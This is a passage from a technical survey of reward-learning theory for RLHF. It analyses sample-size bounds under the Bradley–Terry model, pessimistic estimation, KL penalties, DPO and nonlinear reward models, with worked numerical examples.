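The loss does have a minimum within a ball, but it lies on the boundary. In the citation example the estimate is exactly B, so the data determine only its sign, and its size comes from the assumption. The gradient at such a minimiser isn't zero, which violates the gradient bound in the contraction proof. Projected descent still converges under strong convexity, because a downhill step from θ̂ followed by projection leads back to θ̂. The proof can therefore compare the step from θ with the step from θ̂, where only the difference between the two gradients matters.

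Scheid and colleagues rule out infinite estimates by adding a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖² to the loss. They minimise this loss without any constraint, then map the estimate back into a ball of radius 1. Their feature vectors also have length at most 1, so no true reward gap exceeds 2. Their error bound has a factor of 20, close to 2/γ(2) ≈ 19, so it probably includes the curvature constant. Chen and Tan rule out infinite estimates without using the likelihood. They clip win rates that are too extreme for the assumed range of rewards, then convert each compared pair's win rate into an estimated reward gap. If one response wins all ten comparisons with another, the estimated gap is therefore the largest that the assumed range allows.

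Chen and Tan also bound the rewards directly, instead of bounding the features and parameters separately, which can give a much smaller bound on reward gaps. Suppose there are 4,096 features, each +1 or −1, and the true reward depends on just one of them, with weight 1. Rewards then lie between −1 and 1, so no true gap exceeds 2. But the feature vectors have length 64, so separate bounds allow gaps of up to 128, for which γ is below 10⁻⁵⁵.

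### The price of large gaps

The sample size that the lemma requires grows in proportion to 1/γ².

| Largest gap R | Win rate at that gap | γ(R) | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Increasing the largest gap from 2 to 10 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about five million. Ordinary questions can produce large gaps. If a question has one correct answer, almost everyone will prefer it to a wrong one, and a win rate near 100% implies a large gap.

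Comparing whole trajectories makes the problem worse, because a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. If the rewards at each step can differ by 0.2, the total rewards of two 100-step trajectories can differ by 20, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

The bounds don't necessarily describe how the estimators behave, though. For rankings of K responses, Zhu and colleagues analyse both the likelihood of the full ranking and InstructGPT's method of splitting the ranking into pairs. The bound for the full ranking is much worse, with an additional factor of K⁴ under the root and a γ of e^(−4LB). Yet they also show that, with enough data, the full-ranking estimator is more precise. They suspect their analysis of the full-ranking estimator is loose.

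### How much of the exponential is avoidable

Part of the 1/γ² growth in the required n comes from the proof. The lemma allows a random error of size up to 1 in every comparison, whatever the gap. But an outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is also the comparison's weight in the Hessian, so a lopsided comparison adds little curvature but also little noise. The error in the Hessian norm is therefore of order √(d/n) for large n, with no dependence on γ. Because the Hessian is at least γΣ_D, the error in the Σ_D norm is then of order √(d/(γn)), and the required n grows like 1/γ instead of 1/γ². For R = 10, this reduces the required n by a factor of 22,000.

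With limited data, θ̂ may be far enough from θ⋆ for the curvature to differ between them. Theorists control the difference with a property called self-concordance, which for the logistic function says |σ″| ≤ σ′. If a gap changes by 1, the curvature can then change by at most a factor of e. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) lists a sharper consequence among its lemmas. Applied to the comparison loss, it says that if a gap changes by Δη from its true value η⋆, the loss for that pair exceeds its tangent by at least

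σ′(η⋆)(Δη)²/(2 + |Δη|).

This formula uses the curvature at the true parameter, and the correction grows only linearly with the change in the gap. This step no longer involves the worst-case γ.

The technique comes from research on logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a success or a failure. The probability of success is the logistic function σ of a linear score. The learner's regret is the total success probability it gives up by not always picking the best action. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ and plays the role of 1/γ. According to *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020), existing algorithms had regret bounds proportional to κ√T after T rounds. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret bound has a leading term proportional to √T, with κ only in a second-order term.

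That second-order term can still be large because κ grows exponentially with the length of θ⋆, as *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) stresses. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (Mason, Jun and Jain, 2022) shrinks the term by choosing the early actions more carefully. For some problems, it replaces κ in that term with log²κ, which is about 100 when κ = 22,000.

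These results carry over only partly to reward learning, because a bandit's regret is measured in probability, while a reward model has to recover the score itself. Mistaking a 99.998% success rate for a 99.995% one adds almost nothing to a bandit's regret, but the two rates correspond to score gaps of roughly 11 and 10. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) cites regret bounds of order log T · √(T/κ⋆), where κ⋆ is a similar constant, so a flatter curve actually reduces a bandit's regret.

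A better proof can't remove the remaining factor 1/γ for a fixed set of lopsided comparisons, though comparing other pairs can help. At a gap of 10 the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11 about once in 60,000. In either case, the better response will almost always win all of a thousand comparisons, so the data will rarely distinguish the two gaps.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, take this route for online training, where people judge new responses as the policy improves. They trace the exponential to the relation

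error in the score ≈ error in the win probability / σ′(gap).

Against a weak opponent, a good response and an excellent one both win nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from their win rates which is better. Win rates against an opponent of similar quality distinguish them more clearly. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward relative to the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability against that opponent.

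Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore trains a policy in each round to win against a fixed opponent, then uses that policy as the next round's opponent. While the opponent is still weak, each round gains at least a constant amount of reward, so about R rounds suffice. To come within ε of the best policy, the algorithm needs on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class. This was the first bound for online preference learning under the Bradley–Terry model to grow polynomially with R. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes optimising regret in win probabilities as a separate line of work.

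R⁷ is still large. At R = 10 it is ten million, compared with 22,000 for e^R, and ignoring constants, it is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability itself is linear in known features, which is generally not true of a linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model. An appendix extends the result to more general models.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts after three rounds, while two earlier methods won 72.4% and 73.0%. These differences are too small to be much evidence about exponents. A separate test of the choice of opponent relates more directly to the theory. When both responses in a pair came from the current policy, the policy's win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When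 one response always came from the original model, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed.

### Why theorists keep the features fixed

Theory papers published in 2025 and 2026 still commonly assume fixed features, with only a brief defense. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* introduces the linear reward as "widely used in the RLHF literature" and cites Zhu and colleagues, among others. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also calls it widely used, and adds bounds on the features and the true parameter as standard regularity conditions.

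A more substantial defence rests on how reward models are built. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned language model and put a linear layer on top that outputs the score (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). The numbers entering that layer can serve as φ, and the layer's weights as θ. Scheid and colleagues take their features either from the trained model with its last layer removed or from a separate text encoder.

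But the linear model is exact only if all the layers below the last stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change while the reward model trains, and that their analysis holds the features fixed for simplicity. If the features change, the Hessian regains the term that can be negative.

Even with fixed features, the data may not cover every direction. Li and colleagues say that high-dimensional problems rarely meet such a strict coverage assumption. They study policy training on a known linear reward and prove that, with full coverage and enough prompts, the true parameter is the only stationary point in a bounded region. For 4,096 features, with feature vectors and true parameter no longer than 1, their formula requires more than 10¹⁴ prompts even in the most favourable case. They therefore go on to assume only that coverage improves as the data grow,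 and they bound the policy's suboptimality without recovering the parameter.

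## From reward error to policy suboptimality

If the estimate θ̂ is close to the true parameters θ⋆, the Lipschitz bound limits the largest error in the scores, and a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most twice that error. This argument requires the scores to be accurate everywhere, including on responses that nobody compared.

### The basic chain

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. Let π⋆ maximise J and π̂ maximise Ĵ. Adding and subtracting terms gives

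J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. Each outer bracket is an average of score errors, so neither exceeds m, the largest error on any response. Hence

suboptimality ≤ 2m ≤ 2L‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖.

With a parameter error of 0.14 and L = 1, the policy loses at most 0.28. A linear reward with one feature shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. Let the feature be +1 for one response and −1 for the other, with a true weight of 0.14, so the true scores are 0.14 and −0.14. If the estimated weight is 0, the two responses tie, and a policy that picks the second loses exactly 0.28.

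Each step has its own assumptions:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Descent ends near the minimiser of the loss | Strong or one-point convexity where training takes place |
| The minimiser is near θ⋆ | Bradley–Terry choices, a true reward that the model can represent, and enough comparisons in every direction |
| The scores are near their true values | A reward that is Lipschitz in its parameters |
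| The policy loses at most 2m | A policy that is optimal for the learned reward; otherwise its shortfall in learned reward is added |

The contraction proof covers only the first row. The 0.14 is the distance to the minimiser of the loss, so the bound of 0.28 follows only if the minimiser and θ⋆ coincide. If sampling noise puts them 0.1 apart, the bound rises to 0.48.

The bound 2m can also be far larger than the actual loss. If every score is 10 too high, m is 10 but the policy loses nothing, because the two outer brackets cancel. The loss depends on how much the error varies between responses to the same prompt, so it does no harm that fitting a reward to comparisons leaves its overall level undetermined.

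Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SE-POPO, apply the chain to nonlinear rewards in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They state the decomposition as an equality without the middle bracket, but their proof gives an inequality, which is enough for the argument. They measure the parameter error in the norm weighted by Σ_D + λI, as is usual for statistical bounds, and converting to ordinary distance multiplies the bound by 1/√(α + λ). With 4,096-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, α is at most about 0.001, so this factor is at least 32 when λ = 0. An error of 0.14 in the weighted norm then gives a suboptimality bound of 9 at best.

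### Four actions and one unlucky comparison

The four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues shows that this factor is more than a weakness of the proof. The true parameters are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the third feature is zero for every action. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, and one is between actions 2 and 3, which differ only in the first.

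| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward if action 2 beats action 3 (large n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Action 3's reward is 1 higher than action 2's, but under the Bradley–Terry model it has a 27% chance of losing their single comparison. If it loses, the maximum-likelihood estimate sets the first weight to the parameter bound (B = 2), because no other comparison involves the first feature. Actions 1 and 2 then appear to be the best, and a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest score, gives up at least 1 unit of reward.

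More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 don't reduce the expected loss, which stays near 0.27 or higher. The published theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.1, for every sample size n above 1. One step of its proof is stated for n above 500, but calculating the constrained estimate directly for smaller samples also gives an expected loss of at least 0.26.

The optimisation succeeds here because the loss is strongly convex on the set of allowed parameters for every n, and projected gradient descent finds its only minimiser. But only one of the n comparisons contributes curvature in the neglected direction, so that curvature shrinks like 1/n. In the norm weighted by Σ_D, an error of 2.36 in the first weight counts as only 2.36/√n, or 0.024 for n = 10,000. The estimation error therefore goes to zero in that norm, even though the policy can still choose one of the two worst actions.

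### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that is still plausible. Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, starts from the error bound for linear rewards, which says that θ⋆ probably lies within a distance f of θ̂ in the norm weighted by Σ_D + λI. It then scores a policy by its lowest average reward over all parameters within that distance:

pessimistic value = ⟨θ̂, φ_π − v⟩ − f · ‖φ_π − v‖, with the norm weighted by (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹.

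Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector. The inverse matrix makes the penalty large in directions that the comparisons rarely cover. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Pessimism changes the last bracket of the basic chain. If θ⋆ is among the plausible parameters, the pessimistic value of π̂ can't exceed its true value, so overestimating π̂ is no longer a danger. Only the error for the best policy remains, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

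suboptimality ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖φ_π⋆ − v‖,

again with the norm weighted by (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹. The comparisons now need to cover the best policy relative to v, but not every policy that might look good.

In the four-action problem with v = 0, the penalties on actions 1 and 2 stay roughly constant as n grows, while the penalty on action 4 shrinks as 1/√n, so the pessimistic policy's suboptimality has a bound of order 1/√n. But the constants are so large that, with C = 1, δ = 5%, λ = 0 and the γ that the general bounds imply, the penalty on action 4 exceeds its learned reward of 0.1 until n reaches about 50 million. Until then the algorithm chooses action 3, which has no penalty, and loses 0.1, which is still much better than a 27% chance of losing 1 or more.

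The reference vector v matters because comparisons only measure differences between actions. Suppose there are just two actions, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. With v = 0 and a tiny λ, the penalty on both actions would be very large. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature from the penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

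No algorithm can avoid the coverage factor in general. For problems where this factor is at most Λ, Zhu and colleagues prove that any method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least order Λ√(d/n), once n is large enough. With 4,096 features and Λ = 10, a suboptimality of 0.1 would require about 41 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

A pessimistic method also can't find a good response that is missing from the data. Chen and colleagues give an example with four trajectories, in which the best one has a true reward of 1 and the others at most 0. The data include no comparisons with the best trajectory, and its score depends on a weight that affects no other trajectory. The method gives that weight a low value, so it never chooses the trajectory. This is consistent with the theorem, whose coverage factor grows without limit in this example as λ approaches zero, and with Chen and Tan's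 impossibility result for missing comparisons.

### Errors in functions instead of parameters

For a neural network, distance between parameters is often the wrong thing to measure. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are far apart but define the same reward. A bound stated in terms of reward functions doesn't need to distinguish them.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for any class of reward functions that contains the true one and has bounded values. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function with the highest likelihood and keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of that maximum. Under each kept function, it scores a policy by its average reward minus the average reward of a reference distribution of trajectories. It then chooses the policy whose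 lowest score is highest. The subtraction has the same purpose as subtracting v in the linear case.

For any target policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most

(K/γ) √(c · log(N/δ)/n).

Here c is a constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. N measures the size of the function class, by counting how many pairs of upper and lower bounds are needed to enclose all its preference probabilities to within 1/n. K measures coverage. For each function r in the class, let e_r be its error in the score gap between two trajectories. Then K is the largest value, over all r, of

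(average of e_r between target and reference trajectories) / (root mean square of e_r on training pairs),

or zero if that is negative.

The proof first shows that a high likelihood implies accurate preference probabilities on the training pairs. Dividing the error in these probabilities by the slope of the logistic function bounds the error in the score gaps, and K extends this bound to the target policy. As in the linear case, pessimism prevents overestimates of the chosen policy from doing harm. No step uses a gradient or the shape of the loss in parameter space.

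For linear rewards, log N is of order d log n, and Zhan and colleagues recover the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If a nonlinear reward has p parameters in a ball of radius B and is L-Lipschitz in them, a standard covering argument gives log N of order p log(BLn), without requiring convexity. But for a network with a billion trainable parameters, the resulting guarantee is useful only with many billions of comparisons. A finer measure of the network's complexity might reduce that number.

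Coverage is also hard to achieve. K is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. Each trajectory's ratio is the product of the ratios at its steps. If a policy makes every token of a 200-token response 10% more probable than it is in the data, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as probable. K can be much smaller than this bound if the reward class is restricted. However, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. In one family of problems, the worst-case loss stays above a positive constant no matter how many comparisons there are.

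If the target policy generates the same distribution as the reference, K is zero, and the learned policy is guaranteed, with high probability, to be at least as good as the behaviour that produced the reference trajectories. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend taking the reference from the training data.

Their theorem doesn't address how to solve the optimisation problem, because FREEHAND's first step assumes access to the exact likelihood maximiser. The proof also works with an approximate maximiser. If its average loss exceeds the minimum by q, using it to define the margin only enlarges the set of plausible rewards. The true reward stays in the set, and the bound grows by a term of order K√q/γ. When reward gaps are at most 2 and K = 1, an excess loss of 0.001 adds about 0.3, ignoring constants. Training therefore has to make the loss small but needn't recover particular parameters,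 so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition would be enough where it holds. For a general neural reward, the theorem doesn't guarantee even a small excess loss.

The planning step is also computationally hard in general. For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set of plausible rewards with a penalty term. Two years later, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the theory of learning from a fixed set of preferences as relatively limited and names achieving sufficient conservatism as a primary challenge.

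Chen and colleagues object that nobody can compute K, because it depends on the unknown true reward and requires a search over the whole function class. Developers therefore can't use it to choose which comparisons to collect next. This is true of K itself, but Zhan and colleagues' upper bound on K, the square root of the largest probability ratio, doesn't involve the true reward. A developer who knows the target policy and the source of the data could estimate that ratio on sampled responses, though finding its maximum over all responses is harder. Chen and colleagues' own bound uses the smallest eigenvalue of a data covariance evaluated at the learned parameters, which can be computed in principle. But their bound requires the comparisons to cover every parameter direction, whereas K concerns only the target policy.

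### What the KL penalty changes

Language-model training rarely uses explicit pessimism, but it does use the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for using it. The penalty changes how reward errors affect the policy, because training no longer chooses the single highest-scoring response.

Let π_β be the best policy under the true reward with the penalty included. Any other policy π falls short of it, on the penalised objective, by exactly β times the divergence of π from π_β. If no learned score is off by more than m, the policy trained on the learned reward falls short by at most

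m²/(2β).

For m = 0.14, this bound is 0.01 when β = 1 and 0.10 when β = 0.1, compared with 0.28 from the basic chain. The bound is now quadratic in the error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. When β is below m/4, or 0.035 here, the basic chain gives the smaller bound.

Because of the penalty, π_β falls short of the highest achievable true reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* bounds this shortfall by β times the unpenalised best policy's divergence from the reference policy, minus β times the trained policy's divergence from it. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, the first term is 0.92 for β = 0.1. Lowering β can reduce the shortfall, but it makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward.

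The paper compares reward learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal penalised policy, so that the reward equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The analysis assumes linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features, where the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features.

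Ignoring coverage and curvature constants, and apart from the suboptimality caused by the penalty itself, the suboptimality is of order √(d_R/n) for reward learning and d_P/(βn) for DPO. If both dimensions are 4,096 and β = 0.1, the two are equal at about 410,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, reward learning has the smaller bound. In reward learning, β can also be set to zero to remove the suboptimality caused by the penalty, but in DPO this would make the bound infinite. Reward learning also has an advantage when a simple reward leads to a complicated policy, because d_R is then much smaller than d_P.

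If no linear function matches the true reward exactly, more data can't remove the resulting error. When the best linear approximation is off by at most a on every response, the bound for reward learning increases by a constant 2a. DPO's bound increases by the smaller of 2a and a term proportional to β. Lowering β as the data grow can therefore make DPO's extra term vanish, if some log-linear policy is close enough to π_β.

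The faster 1/n rate seems to come from the penalised objective, not from skipping the reward model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a policy trained on the estimated reward, without pessimism, has an error of order 1/n relative to the best penalised value after n comparisons. The proof relies on a bounded probability ratio between the penalised optimum for any candidate reward and the reference policy.

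If rewards lie between 0 and R, that ratio is at most exp(R/β). For R = 5 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee may be useless at realistic sample sizes. The limit is also little help in judging coverage if the comparisons came from a source other than the reference policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* allows such data, and its bounds retain a coverage factor for the worst-covered direction. The paper states that the penalty doesn't solve the coverage problem that pessimism addresses.

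### Small average error, large loss

Researchers usually judge reward models by their average accuracy on responses like those in the training data. A policy can be far from optimal even when this average is excellent, because optimization pushes it toward the responses with the highest scores.

Suppose every ordinary response to a prompt has a true score of 0, and the reward model scores these correctly. The reference policy also produces a flawed response once in 10,000 attempts, with a true score of −3 but a reward-model score of 2. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the absolute error is 0.0005 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response produces the flawed one every time, so its true score is 3 below the best achievable.

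With the KL penalty, the outcome depends sharply on β:

| β | Share of flawed responses | Average loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 23% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 3.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, so its average error on the reference policy's responses can't show whether a given β is safe. Zhu and colleagues connect their four-action example to overoptimisation, a similar pattern in practice where the true reward first rises and then falls as policy training continues.

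A thousand comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's responses would have an 82% chance of containing no flawed response. In that case the loss gives no direct evidence about the flawed response's score, however well the optimiser minimises it. Pessimism would help if the reward class is flexible enough to include a function that fits the ordinary responses equally well but gives the flawed one a low score. The data cover the good behaviour thoroughly, so the pessimistic policy can keep to ordinary responses and lose almost nothing.

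## Nonlinear rewards with bounded curvature

If a reward is Lipschitz in its parameters, accurate parameters give accurate scores, whether or not the reward is linear. The bound on parameter error used so far assumes a linear reward, which makes the loss convex. Theorists have extended this bound to nonlinear rewards by assuming that the reward has only slight curvature in its parameters.

### Two terms in the Hessian

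Take each score gap η as the first response's score minus the second's, and let the label y, written without a subscript, be 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The loss of one comparison has gradient (σ(η) − y)∇η and Hessian

σ′(η) ∇η∇ηᵀ + (σ(η) − y) ∇²η.

The residual σ(η) − y is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. Only the second term can make the loss curve downwards, and it disappears when the loss is treated as a function of the scores. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* uses convexity in the scores to derive a bound that does not involve the parameters, in which a reward's excess loss limits how far its gaps are from the best ones.

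The two-weight model, whose gap is η = ab, illustrates both terms. At (0, 0) the gradient of η is zero, so the first term vanishes. The model predicts 50% instead of 73%, so the average residual is −0.23 and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.23 and −0.23. The loss curves downwards along the line a = b, which passes through the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At (1, 1) the prediction is right, so the average residual is zero and the second term vanishes. The Hessian then equals the first term, with eigenvalues 0.39 and 0.

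With a finite sample, the residuals don't cancel exactly. Their average at (1, 1) typically has a magnitude of about 0.044 for 100 comparisons and 0.0044 for 10,000. Even this small remainder can give the loss negative curvature in the direction (1, −1), where the first term contributes nothing.

Fitting the labels closely doesn't remove the problem either. In least-squares regression, small residuals leave the first term dominant, but in the comparison loss, σ′(η) shrinks along with the residual. For a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 10, both are about 0.000045, so whether the loss curves up or down still depends on how ∇η∇ηᵀ compares with ∇²η.

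### An error floor that more data do not lower

Zhu and colleagues treat nonlinear rewards in an appendix. They assume that, for every θ in the parameter ball and every response,

|r_θ| ≤ b₀, ‖∇r_θ‖ ≤ b₁ and ‖∇²r_θ‖ ≤ b₂.

(They write α₀, α₁ and α₂, which are easy to confuse with the eigenvalue α.) A linear reward has b₀ = LB, b₁ = L and b₂ = 0. The data covariance Σ_D now averages the outer products of the score gaps' gradients at θ⋆. Their Theorem A.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

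‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B² ),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function for gaps of up to 2b₀. Setting b₂ = 0 gives back the bound for linear rewards. Otherwise (b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B² stays under the root however large n becomes.

If b₀ = b₁ = B = 1 and b₂ = 0.01, then 1/γ is about 9.5 and the floor is 0.095 + 0.01 = 0.105. The error bound is C times the square root of the floor, or about 0.32C. With C = 1 and α = 0.01, an error of 0.32 in the weighted norm may be an ordinary distance of 3.2. The ball's diameter is 2, so the theorem does not narrow down the parameters, even with unlimited data. Larger rewards make the floor much higher. With b₀ = 5, it is about 220, and its square root is about 15.

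The floor comes from bounding the second term by its worst case. A residual can be as large as 1 and the Hessian of a score gap as large as 2b₂, so the proof subtracts 2b₂ from the curvature in every direction, as if every residual had size 1 and lowered the curvature. It subtracts another 4γb₁b₂B because ∇η changes between θ⋆ and other points of the ball. Since θ̂ may be as far as 2B from θ⋆, the proof then multiplies the total by 4B². None of these quantities depends on n. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it "remains open" how to get a bound that vanishes when b₂ > 0.

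Maximum likelihood has the right target despite the floor. Zhu and colleagues also show that the expected loss is the entropy of people's choices plus the divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. It is therefore lowest at θ⋆, even for a nonlinear reward. If θ⋆ is the only parameter vector in the ball that gives the right probabilities on the compared pairs, standard consistency theory implies that the estimate converges to θ⋆, so the floor is an artefact of the proof.

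If there is a second solution, however, the floor may be close to the real error. In the two-weight model with θ⋆ = (1, 1) and a ball just large enough to contain it, the estimate may be (−1, −1) no matter how many comparisons there are. The error in the norm weighted by Σ_D is then 4, compared with 4.8 for the square root of the theorem's floor. Any theorem without a floor therefore needs an assumption that rules out second solutions.

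### Letting the residuals average out

Chen and colleagues, whose *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning* applied the basic chain to nonlinear rewards, remove the floor. (The journal's citation record lists Chen and colleagues under 2026, although the paper's first page is dated March 2025.) As with linear rewards, each residual at θ⋆ has mean zero if people follow the Bradley–Terry model. The matrix ∇²η at θ⋆ doesn't depend on the labels, so its product with the residual has mean zero too. If c₁ bounds every entry of the reward's Hessian, then with probability at least 1 − δ no entry of the averaged second term exceeds

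c₁ √(8 log(2d²/δ)/n).

However, the proof uses the Hessian at a point between θ⋆ and θ̂. That point depends on the labels because θ̂ does, so the residuals and ∇²η are no longer independent there. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the second term at this point with its value at θ⋆ and show that the difference grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two points. This requires another constant, c₂, to limit how fast each entry of the reward's Hessian changes. Zhu and colleagues didn't need this bound on third derivatives.

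They illustrate the averaging with a simulation of two parameters and four trajectories, described by the features (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The reward of a trajectory with features (x₁, x₂) is

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁θ₂x₁x₂ + θ₁³x₁ + θ₂³x₂,

with true parameters (1, −1.1). Averaged over 100 runs, the norm of the second term fell roughly like 1/√n as the sample grew from about 100 to 2,000 comparisons.

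For simplicity, take λ = 0 and let z be the estimation error in the norm weighted by Σ_D. The argument leads to a quadratic inequality,

a₂z² − a₁z + a₀ ≥ 0,

with the coefficients

a₀ = √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n),

a₁ = γ − (dc₁/α) √(8 log(2d²/δ)/n),

a₂ = (8γb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d)/α^(3/2).

Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the compared pairs and the whole ball. For large n, two ranges of z satisfy the inequality, one near zero and one far from it. The data alone can't exclude the distant range, where another minimum of the loss might lie. Chen and colleagues exclude it by making the ball so small that z can't reach it. Their Theorem 1 then gives

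z ≤ (a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂))/(2a₂),

which is close to √(d/n)/γ when n is large and d is much larger than log(1/δ). This is the same rate as for linear rewards.

Theorem 1 assumes that θ⋆ lies in the ball, that the derivative bounds hold throughout it, and that α is above zero, which is impossible with fewer comparisons than parameters. It also requires n to exceed some threshold n⋆ and B to be less than

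(a₁ + √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂))/(8a₂b₁).

Theorem 2, the computable version, has the same form but evaluates Σ_D at the learned parameters, which requires a larger a₀, equal to b₁√(8d log(2d/δ)/(αn)). With d = 84, α = 0.01, b₁ = 1 and δ = 5%, this is about 66 times the a₀ of Theorem 1.

Chen and colleagues improve on the result of Zhu and colleagues when rewards are nonlinear. They also claim a tighter bound for linear rewards, because the bound of Zhu and colleagues doesn't go to zero when λ is a fixed positive number. But Zhu and colleagues allow λ = 0 whenever Σ_D is invertible, which Theorem 1 already requires.

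The averaging also depends on a correct model. If people's true preference probabilities differ from the best available predictions by up to 0.05, the residuals needn't average out, and the second term may be as large as 0.1b₂ even with unlimited data. The first term guarantees a curvature of only γα, which is 0.001 when γ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where no parameters in the ball match the true reward.

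### How small the ball must be

The limit on B turns out to be severe. As n grows, a₀ goes to zero and a₁ goes to γ, so the condition becomes

B < γα^(3/2) / (4b₁(8γb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d)).

Suppose γ = 0.1, α = 0.01, d = 84 and all the other constants are 1. The bracket is 0.8 + 84 + 168 = 252.8, and dividing it by α^(3/2) = 0.001 gives a₂ = 252,800. The condition is then B < 0.1/(4 × 252,800), or about 9.9 × 10⁻⁸.

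Chen and colleagues use d = 84 in their experiment but report no values for the other constants, so the ones here are illustrative. With these constants, any two parameter vectors in such a ball are less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so if b₁ = 1, switching between them changes any score by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. For δ = 5%, the threshold n⋆ is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ comparisons.

The theorem is therefore local. Its proof uses only the distance between θ̂ and θ⋆, so the centre of the ball could be a pretrained model's weights instead of zero. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning inspired them to restrict the parameter space. But the right parameters would have to lie within 10⁻⁷ of the starting weights, so the pretrained model would need almost no further training. Alternatively, B could be about 1 if b₂, c₁ and c₂ were all below 10⁻⁷, but then the reward would be almost exactly linear.

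Some of this severity is slack in the proof. Chen and colleagues convert the ordinary distance into the weighted norm and back again. Bounding one factor of the ordinary distance by 2B instead relaxes the limit to

B < γα / (2(8γb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d)),

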